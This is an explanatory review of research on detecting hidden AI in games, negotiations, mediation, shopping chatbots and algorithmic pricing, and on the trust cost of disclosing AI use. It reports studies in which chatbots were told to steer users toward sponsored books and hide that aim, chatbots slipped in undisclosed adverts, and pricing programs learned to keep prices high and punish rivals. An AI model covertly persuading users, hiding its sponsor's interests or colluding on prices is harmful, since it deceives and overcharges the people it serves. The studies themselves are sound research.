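Each rater compared a person's decision with ChatGPT's in the same situation, said which was the AI's, and could earn a bonus for being right. About a third of the raters first judged the choices alone, then judged again after reading the short reasons the person and ChatGPT gave. The rest saw the choices and reasons together. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), gives the success rate for each decision, which would be 50% if raters were guessing.

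| Decision | How ChatGPT tended to choose | Correct from the choice alone | Correct with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: offer | Offered more than people did | 52% | 68% |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer | Accepted less than people did | 46% | 57% |
| Trust game: whether to send | Often sent | 49% | 62% |
| Trust game: how much to return | Returned little | 49% | 69% |
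| Prisoner's dilemma | Always cooperated | 56% | 73% |
| Stag hunt | Always cooperated | 50% | 69% |
| Coordination game | Rarely chose Earth, the most popular answer | 36% | 45% |

In the ultimatum game, ChatGPT made higher offers than most people and accepted lower ones. Raters who knew that one of the two decisions came from an AI, and who could earn money by identifying it, still did no better than chance. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether generous terms reveal an AI, and it suggests that they don't.

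The prisoner's dilemma was the only game in which the choices alone helped raters spot the AI, but raters could not have done very well even there, because many people also cooperate. Dvorak and colleagues counted an answer as half right when the two choices were identical. If 57% of the human players cooperated, as people facing an unknown partner did, a rater who always picked the cooperator as the AI would have been right 0.57 × 0.5 + 0.43 × 1 ≈ 72% of the time. In the stag hunt, where about 75% of people cooperated, the same rule would have given about 63%. Raters fell well short of both figures, so they missed some of the limited evidence in the choices.

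In the coordination game, raters were wrong more often than right. Most people chose Earth, the obvious choice for matching a stranger, and ChatGPT usually didn't. Raters seem to have assumed that the sensible answer came from the machine and the odd one from a person. People who expect an AI to be good at a game will mistake it for a person when it plays badly.

Written reasons raised success to between 57% and 73% in the other four games, a d′ of about 0.2 to 0.9 by the formula for pairs. ChatGPT's reasons were more technical than people's and often mentioned expected payoffs. The researchers had corrected people's typing and grammar and removed any reason that openly revealed its source, so the difference in style must have been fairly clear. But they used the version of ChatGPT from 30 January 2023, and told it only to pretend to be a person and to keep its reasons short and informal.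 A newer model with better instructions might sound less technical, as the casual agents in Yan and colleagues' group chats showed.

### Suspecting AI and carrying on regardless

The players themselves never saw anyone's reasons. In some versions of the experiment, they could make one decision for a human partner and another for ChatGPT. In others, the partner could secretly delegate to ChatGPT, and the player had to make a single decision without knowing which of the two they were playing with.

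Players treated a known AI worse. The share who trusted their partner with money fell from 74% to 62%, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%, and average offers in the ultimatum game fell from 4.81 units to 4.53. In the 2024 version of the paper, the resulting loss in expected payoffs is about 6%, ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game. This figure comes from matching people's decisions with one another, so it reflects only how people reacted and leaves out what ChatGPT chose. In the published version, average payoffs rise in most of the games when ChatGPT's choices are counted too, because ChatGPT was so cooperative.

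When players did not know whether ChatGPT was deciding, the loss disappeared. Dvorak and colleagues summarise the seven decisions in an index, on which higher values mean choices that help players earn more. Where delegation was open, players scored 0.71 towards partners who had decided for themselves and 0.63 towards partners who had delegated. In the secret version, partners delegated 41% of their decisions. A player who weighed the two possibilities accordingly would have scored about

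0.59 × 0.71 + 0.41 × 0.63 ≈ 0.68

The actual score was 0.71, as if every partner had been human.

These players could delegate to AI themselves and thought others probably would too. When the researchers asked how likely this was, they answered 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 is neutral. This expectation did not affect how they treated their own partner, but Zhu and Molnar's readers rated Alex lower after a reminder that a chatbot might have written the email. The difference may be that an email is supposed to show effort, while a cooperative move in a game benefits a real person whether a person or an AI makes it. People may therefore suspect AI even when they behave normally.

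People delegated to ChatGPT 38% of the time when their partners could see it, three percentage points less than when the choice was hidden. The gap is small but unlikely to be chance, and people may have expected to be treated worse. Participants who delegated also didn't have to write a reason, which probably raised both figures. Players were told that one version of ChatGPT followed its owner's preferences, which it had learned from seven questions such as "fairness or efficiency", but they treated it no better than the standard version.

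People played each game once, with no feedback, so they couldn't learn how ChatGPT behaved. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained for longer, trading coloured chips in groups of three for nine turns per game. The chips were worth different amounts to each player. On every turn, players privately chose whether to use the AI. In one game it suggested offers, in another it commented on the player's own offers, and in a third it bargained for the player.

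Only the game in which the AI could take over clearly raised the group's total gains. Players who didn't use it also gained 21.6% more, because the AI proposed better trades. The study examined gains and why people use AI, not whether they can recognise it, but it suggests one reason AI advice is hard to spot. When the AI only advised, people changed or ignored its suggestions, and the trades drifted back towards what people propose unaided. An observer looking for unusually good offers would therefore be more likely to find an AI that bargains alone than one that only advises.

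### When people know about the AI but not how good it is

Bargaining can hide things besides the bargainer's identity. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set up a market in which AI agents bought and sold its employees' belongings. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted to bargain. Each agent got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

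All the participants knew that AI was bargaining for everyone, but not that Anthropic was running the market four times with different agents. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. One of the all-Opus runs was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

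The same items were for sale in every run, so Anthropic could compare their prices. On average, an Opus agent sold an item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought one for $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the mean price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Participants gave deals made by Opus and Haiku almost identical average fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06. On the seven-point scale they used, 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, and each end meant that it was unfair to one of them. These averages are hard to interpret. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a strong agent's hard bargains as a buyer would cancel out its hard bargains as a seller, and the average would stay near 4 even if participants noticed every one. But participants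 also reported similar satisfaction with the two models' deals, and satisfaction ratings wouldn't cancel out this way.

Participants also ranked the results of all four runs, still without knowing how the runs differed. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. However, the 95% confidence interval for the share preferring the Opus run is about 42% to 76%, so many people may have noticed that they did better with Opus. Those who preferred the Haiku run weren't necessarily mistaken, because the runs differed in which items changed hands, and someone might reasonably prefer a lamp they like to a few extra dollars.

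Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. This is unsurprising, because second-hand prices vary a good deal and, outside an experiment, nobody sees what another agent would have charged for the same bike. Anthropic inferred the gap statistically by comparing 161 items that sold in at least two runs. The volunteers also worked for the company that made the agents and probably trusted them more than most people would.

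Newer agents still differ widely in the deals they reach. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had copies of the same model bargain over the price of a single item. They scored each result from zero, for no deal, to one, for an equal split of the gains. In six-message negotiations where each side knew the other's limit, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.83 and Grok 4.7 only 0.17. When the agents knew only whether a mutually beneficial price existed, both models averaged 0.71. So people who know that an AI negotiated a deal can infer little about how good it is likely to be, unless they also know which model it was and what it had been told.

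### Softening one side of an argument

An AI can help in a dispute by changing the tone of what people say while leaving the terms to them. In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws to chat online (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023). In some chats, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3. On every other turn, the assistant held that person's message and offered three rewordings. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged their right to hold it, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit one, or keep the original.

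Writers accepted a rewording about two-thirds of the time. The reworded messages covered the same topics as the originals but were smoother in ways that software could measure, with more positive emotion, more hedging and more signs of agreement.

People whose partner had received at least one set of suggestions from the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected than people in chats without the assistant. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' views, rising to about 6 points in chats that reached all four sets of suggestions. Opinions on guns changed no more than in ordinary chats, and the effects had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later.

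Argyle and colleagues' article does not state what the partners had heard about AI, or report asking whether they suspected its use. Only the person with the assistant saw a tutorial about it. If some partners did suspect AI, their suspicion did not outweigh the benefit of politer messages. The experiment took place a month before ChatGPT's release, and some people might now suspect a chatbot behind a phrase like "I can see you care a lot about this issue".

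Similar tools exist for people who have more at stake. *LLMediator* (2023) describes a system for settling legal disputes online in which GPT-4 suggests a calmer version of an inflammatory message, and the sender decides which version to send. *SpeakSoftly* (2026) tested AI prompts that appear while couples argue by text, and found that empathetic support changed behaviour more than the other kinds of prompt. A couple who install such a program together both know about it. Separated parents often have to keep writing to each other about school runs and holidays, and either could use a chatbot to take the anger out of a message without telling the other. No study appears to have tested whether the other parent notices.

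A former spouse knows how the sender usually writes when angry, so a calm message would stand out more than it would to a stranger in a political chat. But a parent who is tired of fighting has little reason to question a calm message.

### AI mediators

A mediator is a third party who helps two sides settle a dispute but cannot impose a solution. Most tests of AI in this role use the same made-up dispute. A buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the seller sent the wrong one, and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they have to agree on the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

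*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first compared what GPT-4 and inexperienced human mediators would have written at some point in 20 of these disputes. Without knowing which was which, 106 people chose the more effective intervention, and 71 of them chose the AI's. The researchers didn't ask them to guess who had written it. But the result shows that AI mediation reads well to outsiders, so a party who noticed something unusual about it might conclude that the mediator was good at the job.

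In the second part of the study, humans mediated 98 live disputes between pairs of people. Outcomes tended to be better when the mediator behaved more as an AI would have. This is only a correlation, and easy disputes may have led human mediators and the AI to behave alike. But if good human mediators resemble AI ones, skilful mediation is poor evidence that the mediator is an AI.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, put an unidentified AI mediator into live disputes. They recruited 164 people to play the seller, and gave 55 of them an AI mediator, 50 a human one and 59 none. The buyer was always GPT-4o. Sellers learned only at the end which of the others were AI. To help hide this, the researchers kept sellers with an AI mediator in a waiting room for about five minutes, as if the system were matching them with people.

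The AI mediator calmed the sellers, whose negative emotion averaged 0.24 just before one of its messages and 0.18 just after, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human mediators had no clear effect. In disputes without the AI, there was also no clear change at the points where it would have stepped in. Another AI model rated the emotions, and its ratings matched people's only moderately, so the exact numbers matter less than the comparison.

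However, there were few smooth outcomes to notice. Sellers and buyers failed to agree in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

The mediators' messages, however, differed a great deal. The AI suggested a specific trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The AI typically summed up what both sides wanted and proposed two complete packages, labelled A and B, while human mediators typically remarked that both sides would have to compromise. If the rates follow bell curves, this difference separates AI from human mediators with a d′ of about 1.5, enough for an unbiased judge to be right on 77% of single cases. But a judge would have to know how often ordinary mediators suggest trade-offs, and each seller met only one mediator. Professional mediators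 may also propose packages more often than the crowd workers in this study did, which would make them harder to distinguish from AI.

Hale and Gratch asked sellers for their impressions before revealing the AI, but report no measure of suspicion, so their results can't show whether anyone guessed that an AI was involved.

People who know their mediator is an AI can still find it useful. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), 12 students worked through a scripted disagreement with an AI mediator called Spritz. They felt it softened the disagreement and made it easier to give way. But they questioned the neutrality of such an AI more when they imagined it taking a more active role in guiding or challenging a team. The mediator in the jersey disputes was very active. If disputants with more at stake react as these students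 did, someone who wants them to accept an AI's proposals has a reason to present it as a person.

A human mediator could hide the AI without using a false name, because LLMediator also has a button that drafts a message for the mediator to send. The parties would then be dealing with a real mediator, with a real name and reputation, whose words come partly from GPT-4. An AI can also help before the parties meet. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students prepared for a simulated conflict between roommates by talking to an AI or a human mediator for eight to ten minutes. A roommate who had not been part of that conversation would meet someone who had thought about the chores in advance, but would have no AI messages to examine.

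### The missing experiment

No one appears to have hidden an AI mediator in a dispute between two people and then asked both whether the settlement seemed odd. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such study, though one may exist in psychology or law journals. Existing experiments include only parts of this design. Yan and colleagues hid AIs among people, but in group tasks rather than disputes. Hale and Gratch hid a mediator, but only one disputant was human. Hale, Kim and colleagues had two human disputants, but their live mediators were also human.

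The experiment would not be hard to design. Pairs of people would settle a dispute through a mediator with an ordinary name, who would be a person in half the cases and an AI in the rest. The human mediators are essential because they would show how often people mistake a human mediator for an AI.

A study of whether people find AI-mediated settlements odd would need to be fairly large. If 5% of people with a human mediator called the settlement odd and 15% of those with an AI did, a study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice as many per group as Hale and Gratch had. Researchers would need even more if two people who share a settlement tend to give the same answer.

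The order of the questions would matter too. Researchers would first have to ask participants what they thought of the settlement and the mediator, letting them answer in their own words, and only then ask whether the mediator was an AI.

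## Can hidden AI be seen in prices, trades and recommendations?

Researchers who study shopping already ask their questions in roughly that order. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 American e-book readers pick a book they expected to receive. The researchers asked only afterwards whether the system had seemed biased or had promoted anything. Anyone who said yes then named the books it had favoured.

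Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". The search page put these at the top of the results, and one version of the chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally. The other versions had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Chatbot users knew that they were talking to an AI, but the researchers hid whose interests it served.

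| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

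Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who reported no bias counted as zero, and most people scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot without labels reported bias, though 80% of the books those people named were sponsored. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% reported bias, and 68% of the books those people named were sponsored.

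Some people report bias whatever they see. The figures for the search page imply that about 12% of its users reported bias, and only 24% of the books they named were sponsored, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Every group saw some kind of promotion, so the study has no true false alarm rate, but the 12% is probably close to what it would be. The share who reported bias was barely higher for the chatbot that hid its aim, at 14.6%.

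Hiding the aim made the chatbot less effective for the sponsor, cutting its advantage over the search page by about half. Labels had less effect. The 5.7-point drop in sponsored choices could be chance, and detection accuracy was only 35.1% even with labels in view. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to what the chatbot said. Some may also have thought that an openly labelled advert didn't count as bias.

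The transcripts contained much clearer evidence. The persuasive chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average than those of other books, and far more likely to contain superlatives. The chatbot was also much more likely to attach warnings to unsponsored books. These warnings, and flat descriptions of those books, predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did, so a shopper who looked only for a sales pitch would have missed the stronger signs.

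The outcome also gave people no reason to be suspicious. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. People the chatbot had steered valued their choice about as much as everyone else did. But this was one short session with books costing at most $10, and people may examine advice about a mortgage more carefully.

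*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes a similar result outside shopping. In the study, 179 people used one of three chatbots for everyday tasks, such as getting a diet and exercise plan. One chatbot was ordinary, one slipped in undisclosed adverts, and one labelled its adverts. Most participants didn't recognise the manipulation, and half of those with labelled adverts said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. The adverts made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks, yet many users preferred its answers and found them friendlier and more helpful. Tang and Shin advise users to watch for little-known brands and sudden changes of tone.

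### Traders who cannot tell who is trading

*Studies on interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* (De Luca, Szostek and colleagues, 2011) points out that many electronic financial exchanges are anonymous, so a trader never knows whether the other side of a deal is a person or a program. The trader sees only a list of offers and prices, and there may be no conversation to examine.

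In *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015) tested what people make of this. They put 216 men, most of them students, into markets of six traders. The traders bought and sold an asset that paid a random dividend averaging 24 units in each of 15 rounds. The asset was therefore worth 15 × 24 = 360 units at the start and lost 24 units of value after each round. Everyone could work out this value, but in such experiments prices usually climb well above it and then crash.

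A third of the participants knew they were trading only with people. The rest knew only that a program might be taking part, and half of them were in markets without one. Before trading, everyone saw a word cloud showing how earlier participants expected such a program to behave.

After two full sessions, 13 of the 72 people who had been left unsure whether a program was active said that one had been, when none was. This is a false alarm rate of 18%. The other 82% were right, but they could have been right simply by assuming that everyone was human. Farjam and Kirchkamp don't report a hit rate for the markets that did contain a program, so sensitivity can't be calculated.

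Thinking that a program might be present led people to trade at prices closer to the asset's true value, even though all the traders were human. The estimates imply that mispricing was roughly a quarter smaller. Weaker evidence suggests that prices also jumped less from one trade to the next. An observer who took stable, accurate prices as a sign of automation would have wrongly picked out these markets.

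This effect does not appear in every experiment. The survey *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, describes two studies in which telling traders that a program might be present did not bring prices closer to the asset's value. The effect may depend on whether people are told what the program is like, and on how they are told.

The survey also covers a 2006 experiment by Grossklags and Schmidt that included a truly hidden program, which looked for sets of assets with inconsistent prices and traded on the difference. When nobody knew about the program, the market was rougher, with prices further from their correct values than in markets without one. When the researchers announced it, people traded more cautiously, and prices became smoother and closer to their correct values.

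Trading programs can leave a smooth trace in the gap between two prices. In Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, asset B always paid 24 units more per period than asset A, so with t payments left, B should cost 24t more. The researchers' programs traded whenever they could profit from a gap other than 24t, and each program moved the gap closer to that value. One program waited for people to take at least two further actions before posting an offer, to try to hide its presence. The delay would mislead a trader who expected a machine to respond at once. Someone who plotted the gap against 24t could still see the effect, though careful human traders might produce it too.

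### Steady prices as a sign of collusion

Economists were looking for such traces long before language models, mainly to catch companies that secretly agree on prices. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2005) developed the best-known screen for steady prices from a case in the late 1980s, when suppliers rigged their bids to sell seafood to a US military purchasing centre in Philadelphia. The scheme collapsed after reports of an investigation, and courts convicted several of those involved. The records give weekly prices for one product, frozen perch, and monthly prices for fresh perch, its main cost.

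When suppliers compete, prices tend to follow costs. If fresh perch becomes cheaper, a supplier will lower its bid to win the contract. Members of a cartel have several reasons to leave the price alone. Changing it means negotiating again, and someone may object or reveal the cartel. Members can't easily check each other's costs, so a fixed price removes an excuse for undercutting. A cartel may also pass on only part of each change in cost to avoid making customers suspicious. Each of these makes prices respond less to costs than they would under competition.

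To measure this, an analyst first calculates the mean price over a period and the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a price from that mean. The screen then uses the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation of prices by their mean, which makes cheap and expensive goods comparable. A 10-cent swing is a much larger relative change for a 50-cent product than for a $50 one. The analyst looks for sellers, areas or periods with an unusually low coefficient and an unusually high mean, and checks whether steady costs could explain them.

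| Frozen perch, dollars per pound | During the conspiracy | After its collapse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean price | 3.544 | 2.970 | −16% |
| Standard deviation of price | 0.078 | 0.283 | +263% |
| Coefficient of variation of price | 0.022 | 0.095 | +332% |
| Standard deviation of cost | 0.114 | 0.173 | +52% |

During the conspiracy, the price of frozen perch varied less than the cost of fresh perch, with standard deviations of about 8 and 11 cents. Afterwards the price varied more than the cost, with standard deviations of about 28 and 17 cents. The cost had also become less stable, but by far less than the price. A buyer who knew only that the price was $3.54 could easily have blamed an expensive year for fish. The change in variation was much more striking than the 16% fall in price.

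The same researchers then applied the screen to 279 petrol stations in and around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002. They found no neighbouring stations that combined high average prices with little variation. The highest coefficient of variation in the city was only about one and a half times the lowest, whereas the coefficient for perch had more than quadrupled when the conspiracy ended.

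This could mean that Louisville's stations were competing or that the screen had missed a cartel. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and doubt whether screening is a good use of investigators' time. An earlier attempt gives some support to that doubt. In the 1970s, a US Department of Justice unit investigated identical bids for government contracts, which are about as smooth as prices can be, and found no conspiracies in six years.

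### Finding pricing software through sudden changes

The perch conspirators were people, so their steady prices aren't evidence of AI. Researchers looking for pricing software looked for almost the opposite of steady prices. German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013, which gives researchers a nearly complete record. But the record doesn't show which stations use software, and neither stations nor software companies like to talk about it.

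Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used prices to infer which fuel stations had adopted pricing software. The software's sellers promised that it would react "rapidly, continuously and intelligently" to the market, so a station's pricing should change suddenly when it adopted the software. The researchers tracked how many times a day some 16,000 stations changed their prices between 2016 and 2018, the average size of those changes, and how long each station took to respond when a rival changed its price.

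For each marker at each station, they tested how strongly behaviour differed before and after each week, and took the week with the strongest difference as the candidate break. A single break is weak evidence of adoption, since a new manager or competitor could also cause one. They therefore counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the three markers broke within four weeks of each other.

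About 30% of stations met this test. Most of the breaks fell in mid-2017, when trade publications reported that the software was becoming widely available in Germany. This timing is the best evidence that the method worked, because coincidental breaks would have been spread across the whole period.

The researchers then tested whether the software raised margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price. Simply comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, since well-run stations might both adopt it early and earn more anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's decision to support the software should have little to do with how well one particular station is run.

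Adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but there was no clear change at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted. When both adopted, margins rose by 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre. If the software only predicted demand better, it should have helped lone stations too, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition.

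Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. Each station also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station wins no customers by cutting its price if its rival always matches the cut at once.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), by two of the researchers, describes a later version of the paper that uses four markers. It keeps the number of price changes and the response to rivals, drops the size of changes, and adds reactions to oil prices and to local weather. By this test, only about 20% of stations were adopters, and adoption raised margins by about 15%. Where all stations in a market of two or three adopted, margins rose by almost 40%. The abstract of the published article (Assad, Clark and colleagues,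 2024) again reports that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts.

The number of stations counted as adopters therefore depends a good deal on the choice of markers, though the effect on small markets hardly changed. But the researchers had no list of actual users to check any version against. A station that adopted software before 2016 would show no break and would count as a non-user. One software company named in German trade advertising told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany.

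Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) looked for a different kind of trace on Amazon, where many merchants often sell the same product. They collected four months of prices from every merchant offering any of 1,641 best-selling products. They searched for merchants whose prices consistently followed a target such as the lowest competing offer or Amazon's own price, and identified more than 500 probable users of pricing algorithms. A person could follow a rival's price by hand, but is unlikely to do so through dozens of changes. The method detects only programs that react to prices the researchers can see, so it would miss one that set prices from the merchant's own stock levels.

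In both studies, software was detectable because it was more active than a person would normally be. A customer filling up once a week would see little of that activity, just as nobody in Yan and colleagues' group chats could identify the AI teammates as well as the statistical model did.

### Honest prices that look suspicious

A fixed supply contract is only one innocent reason for a steady price. A restaurant may keep its prices the same because it doesn't want to reprint the menu. Where costs are stable and sellers compete hard, prices may settle just above cost and stay there. In Louisville, prices at a group of gas stations along one road varied slightly less than most, possibly for another innocent reason. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues suggest that oil companies may set prices centrally at some stations, which would make those prices less volatile without any agreement between competitors.

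The economics consultancy Oxera (2018) warns that a market can look collusive without any anti-competitive behaviour, or look competitive when there is some. New technology or a competitor leaving the market can also change how prices move.

The base rate matters here, as it does for polished messages, because cartels are presumably rare. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 markets, 100 contain a cartel. If a screen flags 80% of those and 5% of the others, only about one flag in seven will be correct. The screen can still help an investigator choose which markets to examine, but a flag would be a poor basis for accusing anyone.

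Collusion can also produce unsteady prices. Much of the theory concerns Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and gradually favours those that have earned more profit. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* cites simulations in which such programs learned to keep prices high and to punish a rival that cut them, although nobody had told them to cooperate. It also cites work in which prices rise without collusion, because the programs make similar mistakes or because of how they respond to one another.

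*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes a test for collusion through pricing programs that allows for erratic prices. It assumes that companies choose the settings of their learning programs rather than the prices themselves, and may collude by picking settings that lead to high prices. If two sellers' prices are noisy but similar, the test uses their average. An average near the bottom of the possible range is consistent with competition, while one far above it counts as evidence of collusion. A variance screen could miss a market with such a high average because its prices jump around.

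However, this test requires knowing what the competitive price would be. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues used variance instead because the cost data needed to calculate that price are rarely available.

### What a price record cannot settle

A test for collusion can fail even when the tester knows the competitive price. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes profitable collusion in which each seller's prices, taken alone, look exactly like competitive ones. The sellers collude by coordinating when they charge each price.

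Two shops sell the same item, which costs them 8. Each week, each shop charges either 10 or 12 with equal probability, and all 100 customers go to the cheaper shop or split evenly if the prices match. If the shops choose independently, at least one charges 10 in three weeks out of four, and customers pay 10.50 on average. If the shops secretly arrange to always charge the same price, still choosing 10 half the time and 12 half the time, customers pay 11 on average, and each shop's average weekly profit rises from 125 to 150.

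Each shop's prices have the same mean, 11, and the same variance in both cases. A test of each shop's price distribution alone is therefore no more likely to flag the colluding shops than innocent ones. Comparing the two shops week by week would show that their prices always match, but not why. They may have an agreement, or they may both have bought the same pricing program without knowing that the other had. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* concludes that lawful shared systems and conspiracy can leave the same trace. It suggests asking instead how many independent decision-makers a market contains, which can be answered with public data.

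Shared pricing software is a concern. Clark and Ershov report that tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. The plaintiffs allege that landlords used the software to coordinate on higher rents. Matching rents alone wouldn't be enough for a court to decide whether that happened.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out that a price record also doesn't show how the programs would have reacted to prices that never occurred. Suppose two petrol stations charge the same high price for a year. Each program may be set to punish a price cut by the other, or neither may ever have tried one. The record would look the same either way, because only a price cut would reveal the difference and neither station made one.

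An investigator with access to the pricing programs could test them directly. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities run the software in simulated markets and, for example, have a rival cut its price to see whether the program retaliates to keep prices high. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) summarises similar proposals to inspect the code or test its output, as well as newer statistical tests that need only the output. It also notes that tacit collusion by autonomous programs, in which they settle on high prices without any agreement, does not break the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing. A screen can therefore establish that prices are unusual and worth investigating, but not that anyone agreed to fix them, that an AI set them, or that anything illegal took place.

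An unusual pattern can still be enough to start an inquiry. Abrantes-Metz (2014), in *Recent Successes of Screens for Conspiracies and Manipulations*, describes the case of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate based on figures that banks submitted. In 2008, the Wall Street Journal used a statistical screen to report that someone might be holding the rate down artificially. Her research then found signs of possible collusion among the banks. By October 2014, banks had paid more than $6 billion in fines over LIBOR and similar rates. Abrantes-Metz helped invent a screen, so she has an interest in their success, but the journalists needed no inside access to see that something was wrong.

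### Shoppers who compared their prices

Individual shoppers are in a worse position than those journalists because they usually see only their own price. In 2025, Consumer Reports, the policy group Groundwork Collaborative and the news organisation More Perfect Union used 437 volunteers to compare prices on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. Volunteers in four cities added the same items from the same shop to their online baskets at the same time.

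About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and some had five. The largest differences were about 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost some volunteers $3.99 and others as much as $4.79. Both are ordinary prices for eggs, so nobody shopping alone had a reason to be suspicious. Checking again the next day might not have helped, because prices varied between people and each person's own price could have stayed the same.

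The comparison showed that prices differed, but not why. The link to AI was Instacart's earlier purchase of Eversight, whose software uses AI to run pricing experiments for shops. Instacart said that the tests were random and didn't use shoppers' personal data. It ended the tests in December 2025, within weeks of the investigation's publication.

Two or three people could discover a test like this by comparing prices on their phones. If a shop shows five prices equally often, two shoppers have an 80% chance of seeing different prices. With three shoppers, the chance that at least two see different prices is 96%. But they would have little reason to compare the price of eggs unless they already suspected something.

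## What does it cost to disclose AI use?

When people can't detect AI in a message, a deal or a price, the person using it can still disclose it, but those who do tend to be penalized. The broadest evidence of this comes from *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, participants had less trust in people who disclosed AI use than in people who didn't.

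Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These percentages are only a rough guide, because they depend on how a trust scale is numbered. A drop from 5.0 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 16%, but the same answers on a scale from 0 to 6 would drop from 4.0 to 3.2, which is 20%.

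Trust fell even when the disclosure used softer wording, saying that AI had only done the proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often. A positive view of technology made the drop slightly smaller.

Mistrust of AI or of delegated work doesn't seem to explain the penalty on its own. Glessmer (2025), a university teacher, notes in a summary of the journal article that students trusted a teacher who graded with AI less than one who used a human assistant. People also trusted someone who used AI for a task less than an AI doing the same task alone. According to the newsletter of OBHDP (2025), the management journal that published the study, the penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when people already knew that AI was involved. In that last case people learned nothing new from the disclosure,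 so it may have reduced trust by drawing attention to the AI, much as Zhu and Molnar's reminder about chatbots lowered readers' opinion of Alex.

### Why an admission lowers trust

Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosure lowers trust by reducing legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. People expect human effort in writing, grading and design, so using AI can seem to break the job's unwritten rules. Glessmer adds that people lose a lot of trust by breaking such rules and gain very little by following them.

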